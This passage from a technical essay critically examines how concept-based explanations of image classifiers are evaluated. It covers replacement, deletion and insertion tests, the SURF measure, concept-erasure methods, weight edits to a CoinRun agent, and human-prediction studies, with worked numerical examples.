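It is less clear that the second term is responsible. *FACE* also reports the divergence on 10,000 ImageNet images for different values of λ, the term's weight. It was 0.302 for every tested value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ practically switches the term off, so in this test the method preserved the predictions best when the term had no visible effect.

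The starting point, by contrast, mattered a lot. For the ImageNet class "golf", the divergence was 1.49 with random initial values and 0.09 with NNDSVD. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from how it searches. In another comparison in the paper, however, replacing the KL term with the squared difference between logits raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315. That increase is hard to reconcile with the KL term being inactive.

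Even if the second term works as intended, it doesn't ensure that the groups are units the network itself uses. Both terms of the objective depend on S and C only through their product, so the second term can change what the reconstruction preserves, but it gives no reason to prefer one exact factorization of the reconstruction over another.

The paper nevertheless treats its groups as the features the network relies on. For "gray hair", CRAFT's leading group showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead, and FACE's showed other facial features. The paper concludes that the network actually uses facial features. That is possible, since people with grey hair often have older faces. A direct test would be to change the hair colour in the photographs without changing the face.

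### Scores that random groups can pass

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, also object to replacement tests. An explanation shows its reader each group's strength and importance. A replacement test ignores the importance scores, so absurd scores can't lower the result. It then converts the groups back into activations and runs the rest of the network on them, a calculation the reader can't follow. Earlier versions of the test also checked only the predicted or the correct class. FACE's divergence avoids this last problem because it covers all classes.

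Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation contains. It combines the groups' strengths and importances linearly and compares the result with the network's output for every class. To check SURF against other measures, they randomized more and more of each explanation, which should lower its faithfulness score. Of the measures they compared, only SURF gave lower scores. They also applied SURF to current methods and found that many visually compelling explanations weren't faithful.

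It makes sense that the older measures failed, because random directions can still carry much of a layer's information. If there are as many independent random directions as channels, they can recover the activations exactly, even though none of them means anything.

But SURF can also be too easy to satisfy. In the last layer, an explanation could consist of a single direction, the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, with the vector's original length as its importance. This explanation would reproduce the logit exactly without showing whether the network uses ears or fur. SURF is therefore better at detecting explanations whose numbers don't match the network's output than at confirming that the network uses particular parts.

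### Removing groups one at a time

A deletion test ranks the groups by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the most important, until none is left. It removes a group by setting its strength to zero at every position. After each removal, it rebuilds the activations and runs the later layers. An insertion test starts with no groups and adds them in the same order.

Suppose three groups contribute 4, 2 and 1 to a logit of 7, and the later layers are linear. Deleting the largest first gives logits of 7, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.75. Deleting the smallest first gives 7, 6, 4 and 0, which average 4.25. A lower average is better because a better ranking makes the logit fall sooner. For insertion, a higher average is better, and the average is 4.25 when the largest group is added first and 2.75 when the smallest is.

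This test is a fair way to compare rankings of one fixed set of groups. Fel and colleagues used it and found that Sobol indices did better than TCAV scores, and the advantage held when the groups came from three other factorization methods, including PCA. The test doesn't measure whether the groups themselves are well chosen, because a good ranking of PCA's components doesn't make them easier to recognize.

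Fel, Boutin and colleagues have already proved which ranking gives the best curves in the penultimate layer, so there is little left to test there.

Comparing different sets of groups is harder. FACE does this with the accuracy of the predictions instead of the logit, and turns the deletion curve around so that higher is better:

deletion score = [(acc₀ − acc₁) + (acc₀ − acc₂) + … + (acc₀ − acc_k)] ÷ (k + 1)

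Here acc₀ is the accuracy with all k groups, and acc₁ is the accuracy after the top group is gone. With 25 groups the highest possible score is 25/26, or 0.96, which requires that removing the first group makes every prediction wrong. *FACE* also measures how unevenly the importance is distributed, using the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if all 25 groups are equally important and 0.96 if one group has all the importance. The results for ResNet-34 were:

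| Images | Score | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| | Gini index | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| COCO | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| | Deletion | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| | Gini index | 0.623 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
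| | Gini index | 0.662 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

FACE has the best score in all nine rows and in the nine corresponding comparisons on MobileNetV2. The paper considers a high Gini index an advantage because an explanation with a few dominant groups is easier to understand.

FACE's average index of 0.947 on COCO suggests that a single group usually had almost all the importance, since the index would be 0.92 if two groups shared it equally. Removing that group would naturally ruin the accuracy. But a group that carries nearly all the evidence for "train" may be closer to the class as a whole than to wheels, windows or rails. It would do very well on these scores while explaining little about how the network recognizes a train.

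Deletion scores can also differ between factorizations for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. In the matrix with three positions, groups a and b contribute 5.6 and −2.8. Deleting them in that order takes the total from 2.8 to −2.8 and then to 0, which averages 0. The mixed groups contribute 2.8 and 0, so the total goes from 2.8 to 0 and stays there, which averages 0.93. The lower average is the better score, and a and b get it because they divide the same evidence into larger amounts that oppose each other. Here the better score goes to the pair a person would choose, but it could equally go to components that mostly cancel each other out, as PCA's can.

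### Activations the network never produces

Removing a group can also produce activations that no photograph would produce. Suppose ears in the training images always have fur around them, and a later unit computes max(0, ear − fur). With an ear activation of 2 and a fur activation of 3, the unit outputs 0, as it does for every real ear. If a test removes the fur group, the unit's output rises to 2. This can change the Labrador logit even though the unit plays no part in recognizing real Labradors.

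This is one of two reasons Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They point to earlier work on pixels in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it depended on features it shouldn't use. Their other reason is that setting a group to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may remove part of another one. Averaging over realistic alternatives would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation with so many channels.

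Their first objection is strong for mixed4d, because many ReLUs follow it. It is weak for the last layer, because a linear layer treats unusual activations the same way as ordinary ones, so they can't turn on a unit that is normally inactive. The second objection applies to every layer.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that much depends on the method of removal. Their concepts are directions that CLIP associates with words such as "harbour" or "forest", not NMF groups, but the problem is the same. They look for small sets of concepts that are either sufficient, so the prediction survives when every other concept is removed, or necessary, so removing just that set changes the prediction. In both cases, no smaller part of the set meets the same condition.

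The comparison covered three ways of erasing a concept. The first makes the activations perpendicular to the concept's direction while preserving their match with the other concepts. The second, SpLiCE, rewrites the activations as a short sum of concepts and leaves out the one being erased. The third, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. For photographs that a ResNet18 had correctly classified as cars, the same search looked for sets of concepts whose removal changed the prediction. It found an average of 1,602 sets per image with the first method, 56 with SpLiCE and 167 with LEACE.

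Some of that spread comes from time limits on the search, since LEACE is slow. But dozens or hundreds of different sets can each change the answer, so "the network used the harbour" is one of many possible explanations. Canizales and colleagues focused on sets that recur across images and found that a few short ones covered most images with the same behaviour.

SpLiCE had a more basic problem on VGG19. Rewriting the activations often changed the prediction before anything had been erased, so SpLiCE was dropped for that network. A removal test should follow a check that the rewritten activations preserve the prediction. Otherwise, it can't separate the effect of removing a group from the effect of losing the residual, the part of the activations that the rewriting leaves out.

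### Editing the weights of the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun team also tested whether removing a group changes what an agent does over a whole game, not only its single predictions. They tried to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard without harming its other skills by editing the weights between layer 2b, where they had found their groups, and the next layer.

If v is a group's channel factor, the edit uses the matrix

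P = I − vvᵀ ÷ ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying activations by P subtracts whatever part of them points along v. The team multiplied the next layer's weights by P once, at every relative position, so that the layer ignores this direction on every frame.

The projection differs slightly from setting a group's strength to zero. With a = (2, 1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 0, 2, 1), the activations (4, 2, 2, 3) are 2a + b, so setting a's strength to zero leaves b. Projecting out a's direction subtracts 13/6 times a and leaves (−0.33, −0.17, 2, 0.83). This removes too much because a and b share the fur channel, and it produces negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. These side effects were probably small in CoinRun, where each group had nearly all its weight on one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel.

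The team made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

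After the first edit, the agent failed at buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures hardly changed. If the edit had merely disrupted the network, the agent should also have run into more enemies. This result is some of the best evidence that a network uses a group as the group's name suggests.

The second edit was less selective. Failures at enemies moving left rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but failures at enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, which is too large a change to be chance on 10,000 levels. The team notes that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and run into it after it turned. The group might also respond a little to enemies moving right.

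When the team made the buzzsaws themselves invisible, the original agent failed at them on 32.20% of levels. The edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before other skills suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the group doesn't include, and a reader couldn't discover them from the group's heat map alone.

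The edit tests the agent's actions as well as the value function, because both outputs depend on the same convolutional layers. Testing the actions matters because the team had chosen the groups only for their effect on the value function. But each group was almost a single channel, so the experiment supports reading those channels as detectors more than it supports NMF's way of combining channels.

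### Whether the groups help people predict the network

Another possible test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. *CRAFT* tested this with an existing benchmark. Participants study images with the network's predictions and an explanation, and try to work out the rule behind the predictions. They then predict the network's answers for new images without seeing explanations. The usefulness score is their accuracy over three sessions divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

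The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the network distinguishes huskies from wolves and has a bias for participants to discover. In the second, it classifies leaves using cues that are hard for non-experts to see. In the third, it confuses kit foxes with red foxes in ways that are difficult to understand. The table compares CRAFT with Grad-CAM, a popular method that draws one heat map for a class, and ACE, an older method that clusters the activations of image segments:

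| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

For huskies and wolves, people who had trained without explanations predicted the network's output correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 94% for those who had seen CRAFT's groups. The groups on their own were hardly better than Grad-CAM's heat maps. Most of CRAFT's advantage came from showing both what a group looks like and where it is in the image.

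On the leaves, CRAFT scored only slightly higher than two simpler heat-map methods, which both scored 1.13. On the foxes, it lowered participants' accuracy from about 60% without explanations to 52%, close to guessing between two answers. No other method beat the no-explanation baseline either. The groups may have been misleading, or the images may have been too difficult for any simple rule.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated this kind of study with 465 participants and a rival method. VisionLogic ranks the channels that feed the final layer by their contribution to the predicted class, without factorizing them. It then adds channels until that class has the highest score. On a typical image, a ResNet-50 needed only one channel. To find out what a channel responds to, the method blurs parts of the image until the channel's activation falls below a threshold, and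 shows the part whose blurring caused the drop.

VisionLogic scored higher than ACE and CRAFT on all three of its tasks, and significantly higher on two (huskies and wolves, and otters and beavers). The methods differ both in what they treat as a unit and in how they choose image regions, so it is hard to tell which difference helped. One plausible reason is that VisionLogic checks each region by blurring it, whereas CRAFT produces its heat maps by attribution without such a check.

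The scores can't be compared across the two studies. ACE's score for huskies and wolves was 1.15 in the first study and 1.01 in the second. For the foxes, people without explanations were right about 60% of the time in the first study and 86% in the second, so the two tasks were very different despite their similar names. A high baseline also limits the score any explanation can achieve. For otters and beavers, the baseline was already 89%, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12.

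People can also learn to predict the network's answers from a feature it doesn't use. If the network recognized wolves by the pine trees behind them, and most photographs with pines also had snow, a group that showed snow would still help people predict the network's answers. To catch the mistake, the test would need photographs of wolves in snow without trees, or among trees without snow.
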